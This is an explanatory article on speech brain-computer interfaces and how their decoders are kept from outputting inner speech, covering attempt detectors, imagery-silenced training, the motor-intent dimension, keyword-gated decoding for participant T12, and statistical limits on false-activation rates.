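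The detector looked better in the live test, where it found the right number of words in 92% of 150 sentences. But it also fired five times before the first sentence of a block, and the researchers excluded those detections from both decoding and analysis. This was reasonable in a study of word accuracy, since there was no sentence to compare them with. They would have been among the most useful data for a study of safeguards, though, because they happened when nobody had asked the participant to say anything.

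Detecting an attempt to speak and identifying a word also relied on somewhat different parts of the electrode grid. Electrodes higher on the speech motor cortex contributed more to detection, and lower ones contributed more to telling words apart. A detector can therefore use signals that carry little information about which word the user is trying to say, which is one argument for training it separately from the decoder.

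### One detection for every sentence

Metzger and colleagues' spelling system had to detect an attempt to speak only at the start. To start the speller, Bravo-1 silently tried to say any word he chose. The speller then ran at a fixed pace. After each cue, the system classified 2.5 seconds of brain activity as one of 26 code words, such as "alpha" for "a". To finish the sentence, he tried to squeeze his right hand. The letter classifier also estimated the probability of a squeeze, and the speller stopped when that probability exceeded 80%.

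The attempted squeeze only ended spelling, so it could not prevent a false start. In separate tests, the classifier distinguished attempted squeezes from silent speech 98.4% of the time. Bravo-1 found silent attempts to speak much easier than attempts to make sound. He estimated that he could use the speller comfortably for 30 minutes silently but only 15 minutes when trying to make sound.

This design makes a false start easy to notice, because a countdown appears on the screen before the first letter. Its weakness is that no detector checks whether he is still trying to spell once the speller is running. If someone interrupted him mid-sentence, the classifier would presumably keep choosing letters from whatever his brain was doing until he squeezed his hand. Metzger and colleagues' accuracy figures come from sentences he was deliberately spelling, so they don't show how the system would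 handle an interruption.

### A detector with a second check

Silva and colleagues designed their system for Bravo-1 and Bravo-3 to account for reading and listening, partly because Schippers and colleagues had shown that hearing speech can trigger a decoder. A detector trained only on speech attempts and rest misfired as often as every 27 seconds. The full system added two protections.

First, the researchers improved the training data by recording both participants while they listened to and read words and short phrases, and gave those recordings their own labels. For Bravo-1's detector, they used only the listening examples, because adding the reading examples made its speech probabilities noisier.

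The second was a separate verification model. When the detector fired, this model examined four seconds of activity around the detected start and estimated whether it came from attempted speech, listening or reading. The system identified the word only if the probability of attempted speech was above 65%. The check took about a tenth of a second. Collecting the four seconds of activity took longer, but the word classifier needed much the same stretch anyway.

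In the main test, the participants attempted single words from a list of ten at their own pace, with no other activity, while a podcast played, or after reading part of an article before each attempt. The full system also ran live during the longer sessions without speech attempts. In Bravo-1's memory-recall session, a researcher asked him 21 questions, such as what his happiest childhood memory was, and he thought about each answer for about 18 seconds.

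| Result with the full system | Bravo-1 | Bravo-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts detected | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| Detections that matched no attempt | 1.15% | 0% |
| Reading and listening with no attempts | 18.6 minutes | 7.35 minutes |
| Recalling memories with no attempts | 6 minutes | Not tested |
| False activations in those no-attempt sessions | 0 | 0 |

The 1.15% represents a single false activation, which happened when Bravo-1 laughed. His paralysis causes involuntary sounds. He made 31 during the test, and the system ignored the other 30. This is useful because laughs and groans involve some of the same muscles as speech. The article's abstract reports zero false activations in 63.2 minutes, but that total covers the time he spent reading or listening, so the laugh presumably happened when he was doing neither.

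The extra protections did not noticeably increase missed activations. When the researchers removed them in a later analysis, the share of attempts detected did not change significantly for either participant. However, the percentages in the table correspond to only about four missed attempts for Bravo-1 and two for Bravo-3.

A decoder can have a fairly high rate of false activations and still produce none in a short test. If errors happen at a steady rate and none occur during a test, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is, by a standard rule of thumb, about three errors per test period. The sessions with no speech attempts totaled about 32 minutes, which gives an upper limit of 5.6 false activations an hour, or more than 80 in a 15-hour day. The true rate may be far lower. The six minutes of data on recalling memories give an upper limit of 30 an hour.

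The delay is a more practical limitation. A system that decodes one word at a time can wait a few seconds before deciding whether an attempt was real, but this is much harder for a system meant to produce a voice as the user speaks.

### Using the decoder as its own detector

In T15's conversation system, which Card and colleagues described in 2024, the speech decoder also serves as the detector. It runs all the time and produces phoneme and silence probabilities every 80 milliseconds. A sentence starts when any phoneme becomes more probable than silence. It ends when silence has been more probable than every phoneme for six consecutive seconds, or when he selects an on-screen "done" button with his eyes.

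The system ends a sentence only after 75 consecutive silent estimates, or six seconds, but requires no minimum duration of speech to start one. It is therefore unlikely to miss the beginning of what he says, though a brief error can start a sentence. Over several sessions, the researchers settled on six seconds to avoid cutting him off during a pause or keeping him waiting at the end.

Six seconds is also long enough for someone else to reply. If the reply produced activity in his motor cortex that the decoder read as phonemes, the decoder could add words to his sentence and restart the countdown. During the first eight months, he produced 22,697 sentences in 248 hours of conversation mode. If he had let every sentence time out, the system would have spent about 38 of those hours, or 15%, waiting for more speech. The real figure must be lower because he could use the button instead.

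At first, the system automatically read every finished sentence aloud, so a false detection could lead to audible speech. Preventing unintended speech depends less on the detector now that T15 chooses whether to play the audio. Card and colleagues describe false detections as rare but give no rate.

Systems that synthesise a voice directly have even less room for error, because when speech is streamed, the listener hears the beginning of a false activation before any later check could reject it. Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues, in *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, argue that delays of more than a few seconds disrupt conversation. Their system streams speech from recordings at the brain's surface, and its decoder includes speech detection. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes a system with 256 electrodes inside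 the cortex of a man with ALS, who hears the synthetic voice immediately.

The second system reads brain signals every 10 milliseconds and decodes sounds instead of words. Maitreyee Wairagkar, a neuroscientist who worked on it, told Scientific American that this allows interjections and other expressive sounds that are in no vocabulary. A text system can flag output that makes no sense as a sentence, but a system designed to let the user say "hmm" can't reject a sound just because it isn't a word. It has to use the neural activity to determine whether the sound was deliberate.

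A 2026 review, *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, reports that the instantaneous system effectively suppressed unwanted sound during coughing, noisy vocalisations and nearby conversation. These are the right conditions to test, and coughing is especially hard because it uses the throat and mouth. The review gives no error rate or test duration, so the result is hard to compare with Silva and colleagues' one error, a laugh, in 31 involuntary sounds.

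### Detecting speech from other signals

Some detectors use signals from outside the speech motor cortex. *NeuroVAD* (Dash, Ferrari and colleagues, 2020) detected speech in real time from magnetic fields measured outside the head, with about 88% accuracy. Dash and colleagues tested healthy volunteers and point out that the signals of people with ALS might differ.

In *Distributed cortico-subcortical networks enable robust speech state detection from sparse intracranial recordings*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used thin electrodes that doctors had implanted deep in the brains of four patients to investigate epilepsy. The patients read Mandarin sentences aloud, and a neural network labelled each 100-millisecond segment of the recordings as speech or rest. Accuracy reached about 90% in the best participant, and it was above 70% in all four even when the researchers left out recordings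 from the areas traditionally associated with speech.

Accuracy of 90% is only a starting point for a detector, because at ten segments a second it gets about one label wrong every second before any smoothing. Performance also fell when Feng and colleagues ran the network over continuous recordings, which a working device would have to handle.

The training labels counted pauses within a sentence as speech, because a BCI should not switch off whenever the user takes a breath. "Rest" meant the short period before the first syllable. The network therefore learned to distinguish talking from being about to talk, which is useful but very different from recognising long periods when the user is not trying to speak. The patients could also move their mouths and hear their own voices, and either could have helped the network in ways that would not be available for someone with paralysis.

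Signals from deep in the brain could still be valuable if they reflect the decision to communicate more than the words. The thalamus, a relay structure in the middle of the brain, was among the more influential regions in three of the four patients. One explanation Feng and colleagues offer is that starting to speak involves a general change in arousal. If so, the signal might also change when something else affects arousal, such as a ringing phone. They suggest that automatic detection could be an ethical safeguard by limiting decoding to intended communication. However, the patients only read aloud or rested during the task, so it cannot show whether the detector would do that.

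### Why inner speech can still get through

A network trained on examples of speech attempts and rest learns to separate the two. Its response to any other activity depends on which of them that activity resembles more. Inner speech is a weaker version of attempted speech, so it lies somewhere between the two, and the training does not determine which side of the threshold it will fall on.

Smoothing and minimum durations filter out brief errors, but they do little to exclude inner speech, because a silently rehearsed sentence can last as long as a spoken one. Verification has a similar limitation. Silva and colleagues' second model could output only "attempted speech", "listening" or "reading", so it would have to assign inner speech to one of these labels.

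T15's 2024 system seems more likely to start a sentence by mistake, because it does so whenever the evidence for a phoneme is stronger than the evidence for silence. Kunz and colleagues found that inner speech can produce evidence for phonemes even in decoders trained only on attempted speech. They did not test this system's rule for starting a sentence, so how often it would do so by mistake in ordinary use is unknown.

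There are still reasons to expect detectors to ignore some inner speech. A person who sees a word and waits for a cue to say it may well rehearse it silently, and both Metzger's and Silva's detectors learned to label that wait as preparation instead of speech. The minutes labelled as rest probably contained some verbal thought too. The detectors may therefore have been accidentally trained to ignore inner speech. Bravo-1 spent six minutes thinking about his life without triggering a detection. A detector could also use the motor-intent dimension described in the previous section.

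That last result is the most direct, but it is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much of the six minutes he spent thinking in words. When asked about his happiest childhood memory, for example, he may have just pictured it. He also has surface electrodes, so a good result for him may not carry over to T15, whose electrodes penetrate the cortex.

False activations from inner speech are hard to measure because, as He et al. note, imagined speech has no observable sound to serve as a reference. Silva et al. identified real attempts from Bravo-1's voice and from video of Bravo-3's face, and counted any other detection as false. Researchers can count how often a detector activates while a participant makes no attempt to speak, and can encourage verbal thought with tasks such as silent counting. They would need about three hours of such recordings with no false activations to show with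 95% confidence that the rate is below one an hour.

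## Training decoders to stay silent during inner speech

One way to stop a decoder from responding to silently rehearsed sentences is to record some inner speech and train the decoder to output silence for it. Kunz and colleagues call this imagery-silenced training, and they call the usual method, which uses attempted speech alone, imagery-naive training.

In an offline test with three participants, the new method largely stopped the decoder from responding to imagined sentences, with little loss of accuracy on attempted ones. The test was small, though, and the inner speech in it was probably easier to recognise than private thought.

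### One sentence labelled two ways

The participants tried to say each sentence once and imagined saying it once. The sentence appeared above a red square, and they began when the square turned green. The researchers labelled each attempted sentence with its phonemes, as usual, and each imagined sentence with only the silence token.

The sentence "I need music" can be made from the 50-word vocabulary of this test. In the format that Kunz and colleagues use for phoneme labels, where SIL is the silence token, the two methods would label it like this:

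| Recording | Imagery-naive training | Imagery-silenced training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech | AY SIL N IY D SIL M Y UW Z IH K SIL | The same phoneme labels |
| Inner speech | Not used | SIL |

The decoder already has a silence token, so it needs no new output, and the training algorithm stays the same. Written out, imagery-silenced training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(phonemes | attempted speech) − Σ log P(silence | inner speech)

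The first sum covers the attempted sentences and the second covers the imagined ones. Imagery-naive training has only the first sum.

The second sum penalises phonemes anywhere in an imagined sentence. A four-second recording produces 50 outputs, one every 80 milliseconds. If the network gave phonemes a combined probability of 1% at each step, the probability of it outputting none in the whole recording would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 0.1% per step it would be about 95%. Training therefore keeps lowering these probabilities even when they are already low.

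The two sums conflict because the word "music" produces a similar pattern of neural activity whether the person attempts to say it or imagines saying it. The attempted and imagined sentences were identical, so the network can reduce both sums only by using a difference between the two recordings other than the wording.

### The motor-intent dimension

Kunz and colleagues found a suitable difference in a separate experiment with single words. All four participants, including T17, attempted some words, imagined others and listened to others. The three tasks came in random order within the same block of trials, so drift in the recordings could not be mistaken for a difference between the tasks.

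Each trial gave a list of 128 numbers for each electrode array, written here as x. The researchers averaged x over all the attempted trials to get c_as, and over all the inner speech trials to get c_is. The motor-intent dimension is the direction from the second average to the first:

v = (c_as − c_is) / ‖c_as − c_is‖

Dividing by the length of the difference leaves only its direction. The product x · v then shows how far along this direction a trial lies. To remove the dimension, the researchers subtracted that part of the activity from every trial:

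x_res = x − (x · v) v

For example, suppose there are two measurements and two words, and the measurements average (9, 12) for attempted speech and (6, 8) for inner speech. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

| Trial | Activity x | Position x · v | Activity after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted "ban" | (13, 9) | 15 | (4, −3) |
| Attempted "were" | (5, 15) | 15 | (−4, 3) |
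| Imagined "ban" | (8, 6.5) | 10 | (2, −1.5) |
| Imagined "were" | (4, 9.5) | 10 | (−2, 1.5) |

For attempted "ban", the position is 0.6 × 13 + 0.8 × 9 = 15. Subtracting 15 × (0.6, 0.8) = (9, 12) from (13, 9) leaves (4, −3).

Before the removal, a decoder could separate attempted from imagined words with a cut-off at 12.5. Afterwards, it could still distinguish "ban" from "were", but the signals for attempted and imagined "ban" would point in the same direction and differ only in size. A half-hearted attempt to say "ban" could then produce the same signal as imagining it.

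The example also shows why drift is a problem for this safeguard. If the two measurements fell by 3 and 4 overnight, attempted "ban" would become (10, 5), and its position would drop from 15 to 10. The decoder would classify a real attempt as inner speech and stay silent. Drift in the opposite direction would make the decoder output inner speech.

### What removing it did

In the real recordings, the gap between attempted and inner speech was about as large as the typical distance between words for T12, T16 and T17, and larger for T15. For inner speech, T12 imagined moving her mouth, while T15 and T17 imagined hearing someone else's voice. Imagining hearing someone else is presumably less like trying to speak, so T15's larger gap may partly reflect his strategy.

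The researchers then trained a simple classifier to choose among 14 options, an attempted and an imagined form of each of the seven words. It rarely confused the two forms when the motor-intent dimension was intact. Removing that dimension made it more likely to mistake an attempted word for the same word imagined, or the reverse. The classifier still identified the word, regardless of form, about as accurately as before, but its accuracy at identifying the form fell significantly in all four participants.

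So this signal mainly shows whether the person is trying to speak, and says little about which word they have in mind. The classifier still did fairly well overall without this signal. Kunz and colleagues suggest that it may have used the remaining difference in size, as it could in the example above.

T17 can move only his eyes, so his attempted and imagined words look the same to an observer, but they were about as distinguishable in his brain activity as in T12's. The motor-intent signal therefore doesn't depend on the person moving their mouth or hearing themselves make a sound.

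The experiment doesn't show that the sentence decoder relies on this signal. A direct test would be to remove the motor-intent dimension from the sentence recordings, repeat the imagery-silenced training and check whether the decoder started to output inner speech. Kunz and colleagues don't report doing this. Their explanation is plausible, but the network could also have learned from differences in the size of the signals or from changes in them over time.

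### Thirty sentences per participant

The researchers tested the full method on recordings from T12, T15 and T16. For each participant, they held back the last 30 sentences and trained on the earlier ones. They trained ten networks with each method, starting from different random values, or "seeds".

They scored attempted speech by word error rate. For inner speech, they counted a trial as a failure if the network produced anything other than silence, even a single phoneme that the language model would never have turned into a word.

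Kunz and colleagues graph the failure rates for both methods but give no percentages in the text. They describe imagery-silenced training as robustly preventing false outputs and largely preserving accuracy on attempted speech. Without the percentages, it is hard to compare the method with other safeguards or estimate how many errors would remain in daily use.

The researchers also compared the networks' outputs when a participant attempted a sentence and when the same participant imagined it. They aligned the two outputs in time and measured the correlation between the phoneme scores. With imagery-naive training, the scores were highly correlated, so an imagined sentence produced much the same output as an attempted one. The correlation was much lower with imagery-silenced training.

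Even if a network made no errors on 30 imagined sentences, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would be about 10%. A failure rate that high would mean about two leaks an hour for someone who silently rehearses 20 sentences an hour. Training ten networks helps to rule out a lucky starting point, but all ten were tested on the same 30 sentences.

The comparison with imagery-naive training may also overstate the new method's benefit. Every recording in that training contains an attempted sentence, so the network is never trained on a recording that should produce only silence. It might produce stray phonemes even when the person is resting. A network trained on attempted speech and rest, with the rest labelled as silence, would have been a useful third comparison. If it had ignored inner speech nearly as well as the imagery-silenced one, users could skip recording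 inner speech examples. Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that T15's 2024 system was highly specific to attempted speech without imagery-silenced training.

### Why live use would be harder

Participants mixed attempted and imagined speech only for single words. They attempted and imagined sentences in separate blocks, and the public dataset from Kunz and colleagues stores the two in separate files. The network could therefore have learned to recognise some feature of the block as well as the difference between attempting and imagining. The New York Times (2025) reported that the computer had ignored the imagined sentences, but wrongly said that participants had mixed them with attempted ones.

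The study subtracted each block's average activity, which should remove a constant shift between blocks but not every kind of change, such as a signal that becomes more variable. The subtraction may also remove some of the motor-intent difference. Using separate blocks may therefore have made the task both easier and harder, and the published results don't show which effect was larger.

A live system can't calculate the average for a block that hasn't finished. The real-time decoders in the same study instead adjust to recent neural activity, which at home depends on what the user has been doing. The running average might rise enough after ten minutes of steady talking to make the next speech attempt look weaker, or fall enough after a quiet hour to make inner speech look stronger. Kunz and colleagues have not reported a real-time test of imagery-silenced training, so it is unknown whether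 these changes would be large enough to cause errors.

The researchers also discarded trials interrupted by coughing, care needs, someone entering the conversation or noise such as a passing train, because the participant couldn't do the task properly during them. That is fair when measuring accuracy, but a home decoder has to stay silent through all of these interruptions. The recordings also omit the breaks between blocks.

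In an interview with Goldman (2025), published as *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication*, the study's senior author, Frank Willett, called the new training and a separate password method "extremely effective". The journal article more cautiously describes them as initial explorations, which fits the evidence better.

### Imagined sentences and private thought

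The decoder learned to ignore sentences that participants had read on a screen and then deliberately imagined. Private thought may be faster and more fragmentary, and may come with pictures or memories. The decoder would ignore private thought only if it resembled the training examples closely enough, or differed from attempted speech in the same way they do.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much private thought takes the form of sentences. Evelina Fedorenko of MIT told the New York Times that much spontaneous thought "is just not well-formed linguistic sentences". Christian Herff of Maastricht University was more impressed by the shape-counting experiment and said that some people do seem to think this way.

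If Fedorenko is right, a decoder would have fewer private sentences to reveal. Willett also told Goldman that any inner speech leaking from a current system would probably come out garbled. But garbled speech is still a false activation, and training on well-formed imagined sentences may not prevent it.

A better test would use recordings of people counting or thinking freely, which Kunz and colleagues already have for T15 and T16. They report no results for an imagery-silenced decoder on those recordings. The counting data are public, but the researchers collected them about eight or nine months after the sentences from the 50-word vocabulary, so the test would first have to account for drift.

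Even a reliable motor-intent signal would leave some private speech unprotected. A person may mutter a phone number to remember it, or swear under their breath, intending to move their mouth but not to tell anyone. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* argues that researchers should study communicative intent, meaning whether a signal is meant for someone else, but acknowledges that the concept is still hazy. Motor intent is easier to measure and usually overlaps with communicative intent, but users would still need a way to stop the output when they mutter.

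### When attempts become less effortful

Imagery-silenced training relies on a fairly stable difference between attempted and inner speech, but users can change how they attempt to speak. T15 at first made sounds when using his home system, but over time he switched to moving his face silently, which he found easier. Card and colleagues report that his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute after the change. On test sentences, his accuracy was above 99% when he made sounds and 96.5% when he didn't, which may reflect differences in brain activity between the two strategies.

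Silent mouthing is still attempted speech, so a decoder should transcribe it. But a decoder trained to separate voiced attempts from inner speech might suppress some quieter attempts, particularly when the user is tired. A user who finds that less effort works just as well may also keep trying less hard, until the attempts resemble the inner speech that the decoder was trained to ignore.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the decoder with new examples of both kinds of speech. In the original sessions, participants completed one to five blocks of 40 to 50 sentences, each block twice, before the researchers trained a decoder. That would be demanding for someone with ALS, though a later update might need fewer examples.

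New examples can also introduce errors, because nobody can check whether a person only imagined a sentence, as instructed, or also tried to say it. If the user slips into faint attempts to speak, those attempts will be labeled as silence and the decoder will learn to ignore them. A developer would need to measure missed activations after every update, including on days when the user is tired.

### Adding listening, reading and rest

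The same approach could cover other activities that cause false activations. Developers could record the user listening, reading and resting, and label everything as silence. Silva and colleagues did something similar with their speech detector, but labelled only rest as silence and gave the other activities their own labels.

A single silence label works with an existing speech decoder without changing its outputs. Separate labels require more outputs, but they let the developer see whether a false activation came from confusing speech with listening or with reading. They may also be easier for a network to learn, since brain activity during listening doesn't look much like activity at rest.

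Silva and colleagues found some evidence that these states are separable. Even the electrodes that responded to attempted speech, listening and reading responded to each with a different pattern over time and across frequencies. A network could use those differences to tell the states apart, much as the imagery-silenced decoder is supposed to use motor intent.

Their system also has stronger evidence from live use, where participants could still trigger it while a podcast was playing. This matters because a decoder trained to go silent whenever it detects listening might ignore a user who tries to interrupt someone.

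The training also lasted reasonably well for Bravo-1. Forty-eight days after his other live tests, the same detector produced no false activations while he recalled memories for six minutes. Kunz and colleagues, by contrast, trained and tested their imagery-silenced networks on sentences from a single day for each participant. But Silva and colleagues detected attempts at isolated words using electrodes on the surface of the brain, so their result may not transfer to a sentence decoder with penetrating electrodes.

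No other group appears to have published a replication of imagery-silenced training or a real-time test of a large-vocabulary decoder that treats inner speech, listening and reading as silence. Most of the components for such a real-time test already exist, and it would be more informative than another offline comparison on a few dozen sentences.

### People who want to use inner speech

Imagery-silenced training is unsuitable for people who want to communicate by inner speech, as T12, T15 and T16 would prefer to, because it suppresses both their private thoughts and the sentences they mean to send. He and colleagues suggest that inner speech may also appeal to people with severe fatigue or anarthria, although its signals can be weaker and harder to align in time.

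T17's results suggest that anarthria alone doesn't rule out a decoder for attempted speech. His attempts produced stronger signals than his inner speech, even though he could not move his mouth. He might be able to use a decoder trained to stay silent during inner speech, if he could keep up the effort. His data cover single words only, and he wasn't in the sentence test.

Some people have damage to the speech motor cortex from a stroke or certain forms of ALS. According to *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, many of them will probably need decoders that use other language areas. Those areas may not have a comparable signal for motor intent, so a safeguard that depends on that signal might not work for these people.

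Users of an inner speech decoder imagine both the sentences they want to share and those they want to keep private, without trying to move their mouths. The motor-intent dimension therefore offers no obvious way to separate the two, and users have to signal in some other way which sentences the decoder should release.

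## Imagined keywords that unlock decoding

A person using an inner speech decoder could mark the start of a message by imagining an agreed phrase. Kunz and colleagues built such a keyword gate for participant T12. It kept the screen blank until it detected "chitty chitty bang bang" in her inner speech, and it responded correctly to 79 of 80 sentences.

That is a good result for such a simple rule, but half of the sentences began with the phrase, and the researchers had built that frequency into the language model. The phrase would be much rarer in use at home.

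### How the gate works

The researchers wanted a phrase that was phonetically complex and that people would rarely say otherwise. They treated it as one long word, "chittychittybangbang".

T12 saw sentences made from a 50-word vocabulary and said them silently by imagining the mouth movements. When a sentence had an asterisk in front of it, she was supposed to imagine the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang" first. For these trials, the researchers added the phrase's phonemes to the start of the training labels. The labels for "* I need good music" began with CH IH T IY twice and B AE NG twice, followed by a silence token and the sentence's usual phonemes.

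The network therefore learned the phrase as it would learn any other word. It also trained on recent speech data from other research sessions.

Next, the researchers changed the language model by taking the training text for the 50-word version and adding a second copy with the phrase at the front of every sentence. "I need music" and "chittychittybangbang I need music" were now equally common, so the model treated a sentence as no less likely with the phrase than without it.

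Finally, a rule in the real-time decoder suppressed all output unless the language model detected the keyword phrase. If T12 imagined "I need good music" without the keyword phrase, the network would still estimate the phonemes and the language model would still search for the most likely words, but the rule would keep the screen blank.

### What still runs behind a locked gate

The journal article's methods section describes a rule that acts only on the output, so the decoder keeps decoding while the gate is locked. Some descriptions for the public get this wrong. Erin Kunz told the podcast host Weiler, in *Could brain implants read our thoughts?*, that the person has to think of the phrase "before the system will begin decoding anything". Frank Willett told Stanford Report (2025) that the password prevents inner speech from being decoded.

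Whether the discarded words stay private therefore depends on what the software stores.

A separate keyword detector could avoid transcribing private sentences while it waits for the keyword. It would report only whether the phrase was present, so it couldn't transcribe a sentence even if it read the signal well. The full decoder would start after a detection. Voice assistants use dedicated detectors for their wake words, and these can be small. In *To Wake-up or Not to Wake-up*, Saidutta, Srinivasa and colleagues (2023) worked with models that had as few as 13,000 parameters. Kunz and colleagues didn't test a separate detector, and a small one might recognise an imagined phrase less reliably than their full decoder, which used a language model.

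### Eighty trials in one session

In a single session in December 2024, T12 imagined the same 40 sentences with and without the phrase. The gate was supposed to show output after the phrase and leave the screen blank without it. It did so correctly in 98.75% of trials (95% confidence interval 93.23% to 99.97%).

Kunz and colleagues don't say whether the one failure was a false unlock, in which the gate opened without the phrase, or a missed unlock, in which it stayed shut after the phrase. A false unlock is much worse for privacy because it may put a private sentence on the screen, whereas a missed unlock means the user has to try again. Their public dataset includes these trials, so another group could find out which it was.

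Until someone does, there are two ways to read the result:

| If the one failure was | False unlocks (95% upper bound) | Missed unlocks (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| A missed unlock | 0 of 40 (7.2%) | 1 of 40 (11.3%) |
| A false unlock | 1 of 40 (11.3%) | 0 of 40 (7.2%) |

After the keyword unlocked decoding, the word error rate was 43.45%, or about two errors in a five-word sentence. T12's rate with the same vocabulary had been 24% about a year earlier, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. The article doesn't explain the difference, which could come from the extra phrase, changes in her recordings, or a bad day.

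Still, the same decoder that got more than two in five words wrong missed the phrase at most once in 40 attempts. A long, distinctive phrase is evidently much easier to recognise than ordinary words, so a gate may work well even if the decoder is otherwise inaccurate.

### What forty trials without the phrase can show

Only the 40 trials without the phrase say anything about false unlocks. Suppose that all of them went well. If the true chance of a false unlock is p for each private phrase, the chance of getting 40 correct results in a row is

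(1 − p)⁴⁰

The chance of passing the test falls to 5% when p is about 7.2%, which means the gate opens by mistake on about one private phrase in 14.

For someone who thinks 1,000 private phrases a day, about one per waking minute, a rate of 7.2% would mean 72 false unlocks a day. If the one failure was a false unlock, the upper bound rises to about 113 a day. The real number could be far lower, and although the test can't rule out 72 a day, it gives no reason to expect a number near that.

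To show with the same confidence that there would be fewer than one false unlock a day, p would have to be below 1 in 1,000. Solving

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05

gives n ≈ 3,000 trials without a single error. A limit of one a month would need about 90,000.

These figures assume that the trials are independent and equally likely to fail, and both assumptions are unlikely to hold at home. If the title song from the film gets stuck in someone's head, the gate might open 20 times in an afternoon and then not at all for weeks. A shift in the recordings could also affect every phrase on a particular day. Running three thousand trials in one good session would not reveal either problem.

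The choice of sentences also matters. Repeating the same 40 sentences 75 times would produce 3,000 trials but little evidence about how the system responds to other thoughts. All the sentences came from the 50-word vocabulary, and the article describes no trials with phrases chosen to sound like the keyword.

Researchers wouldn't need to cue 3,000 sentences, though. They could run the gate in the background while the user reads, listens to the radio or talks to a visitor, and count any detection as a false unlock if the user isn't trying to unlock the system. The software could record the time of each detection and discard the words. This would tire the user less than a formal test and would produce an hourly rate of false unlocks.

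### When the phrase is rare

Preparing the language model for a keyword half the time was reasonable in an experiment where half of the sentences began with one. At home, a user might think hundreds or thousands of phrases for each deliberate unlock, so a detection would be weaker evidence that the user meant to unlock the decoder.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

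The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the recorded brain activity is if the person imagined the keyword than if they imagined something else. Suppose it is 10,000, which is strong evidence. If half of all phrases begin with the keyword, the odds that the person imagined it rise from 1:1 to 10,000:1, or 99.99% confidence. If only one phrase in 1,000 does, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 10:1, or 91% confidence.

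| Share of phrases that begin with the keyword | Confidence at a ratio of 10,000 | Confidence at a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.99% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50.0% | 1.0% |

At one in 1,000, about one in 11 detections with evidence this strong would be false, even though the brain activity is as clear as it was in the laboratory. With weaker evidence, most detections would be false.

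(The ratios are made up for illustration, since the study doesn't report any. The real decoder also picks the best-scoring sentence and doesn't calculate a confidence in this way. But the language model's expectations are part of that score, so they push the result in the same direction.)

A developer could correct the language model by making the keyword as rare in its training text as it is in the user's day. Unlocking would then require more evidence. Suppose a stray thought resembles the keyword, producing neural signals that are five times as likely if the user imagined the keyword as if they did not. If the model assigns the keyword a starting probability of 50%, these signals would raise it to 83%, and decoding would probably unlock. If the starting probability is 1 in 1,000, the signals would raise it to only 0.5%, and decoding would stay locked.

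The correction also makes a weakly imagined phrase harder to detect. If a tired user imagines the phrase weakly and the ratio is only 200, the first model's confidence would be 99.5% and the second's about 17%. The user would have to repeat the phrase, perhaps several times. Because the correction changes both the detection rate and the false unlock rate, a developer would have to measure them again together. It would be wrong to combine the detection rate from the published test with the corrected model's lower false unlock rate.

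### Choosing a phrase

One way to get stronger evidence is to use a longer keyword. The phrase has 14 phonemes. If each gave independent evidence favouring the keyword by two to one, the combined ratio would be 2¹⁴, or about 16,000 to one. A four-phoneme word such as "open" would give a ratio of 16 to one.

The true gain is probably smaller because the phrase repeats itself. It contains only seven different phonemes, and a decoder that mistakes the first "ch" for something else may well make the same mistake with the second. A phrase of the same length with more varied phonemes might work better. But the repetition gives it an unusual rhythm, which could help the network.

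Willett suggested another phrase to Stanford Report, "Orange you glad I didn't say banana", the punchline of a children's joke. It has a greater variety of sounds, but it is made of seven common words. If the decoder had to get all seven right, the phrase would usually fail to unlock decoding at a word error rate like T12's. The developers would probably have to treat it as a single word, as they did with "chittychittybangbang".

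Vocabulary size also affects the choice of keyword. T12's language model had only 51 words, none of them much like the keyword. With 125,000 words, the same brain activity might also match "city", "kitty" or "bang". That should make false unlocks rarer, because the model can match a stray sound to another word, but it could make missed unlocks more common. A phrase that works well with a small vocabulary would need to be tested again with a large one.

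### What wake words can teach

Erin Kunz compared the phrase to "Hey, Siri" and "Hey, Alexa" in the interview with Weiler. Voice assistants pose a similar engineering problem because they process sound continuously and have to find a short phrase among hours of other speech. Their developers also struggle with false alarms.

Saidutta and colleagues reduced false alarms by splitting keyword detection into steps. Their system first determines whether a sound is speech, then whether it resembles a keyword, and finally which keyword it is. False alarms fell by up to a factor of eight on held-out recordings similar to the training data, and by up to a factor of seven on other kinds of recordings.

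A keyword gate for a BCI could use the same steps, first detecting whether the person is using inner speech at all. The second step would need training examples of phrases that nearly match the keyword. Even if the full eightfold reduction carried over to BCIs, 72 false unlocks a day would only fall to nine.

The comparison with other kinds of recordings may be the more useful part to copy. T12's test used sentences from the same small vocabulary as the training data, so it corresponds to the easier of the two tests.

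An inner speech decoder that unlocks by mistake can reveal words the user never said aloud, whereas a voice assistant that wakes by mistake picks up sounds that anyone in the room could have heard. An error rate that people tolerate in a voice assistant may therefore be much too high for an inner speech decoder.

### Thinking of the phrase by accident

A rare phrase stops being rare in a user's thoughts once it becomes their keyword. Someone who unlocks a decoder with it every day will also think about it when explaining the system to a visitor, wondering whether the decoder is locked, or trying not to unlock it. These thoughts contain the right words, so more accurate decoding won't stop them from unlocking the decoder.

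Weiler joked that a user who wanted to watch the film would need a workaround, and Kunz agreed. But hearing or reading the phrase could be a real problem, because both also activate the speech motor cortex. Heard syllables triggered the classifier that Schippers and colleagues tested, although it wasn't designed to detect a particular phrase.

The decoder might therefore unlock when a visitor says "chitty chitty bang bang" aloud, or when the user reads the phrase in a message or an on-screen reminder. The published test can't settle this, because its trials used an asterisk as the cue and participants neither heard nor read the phrase.

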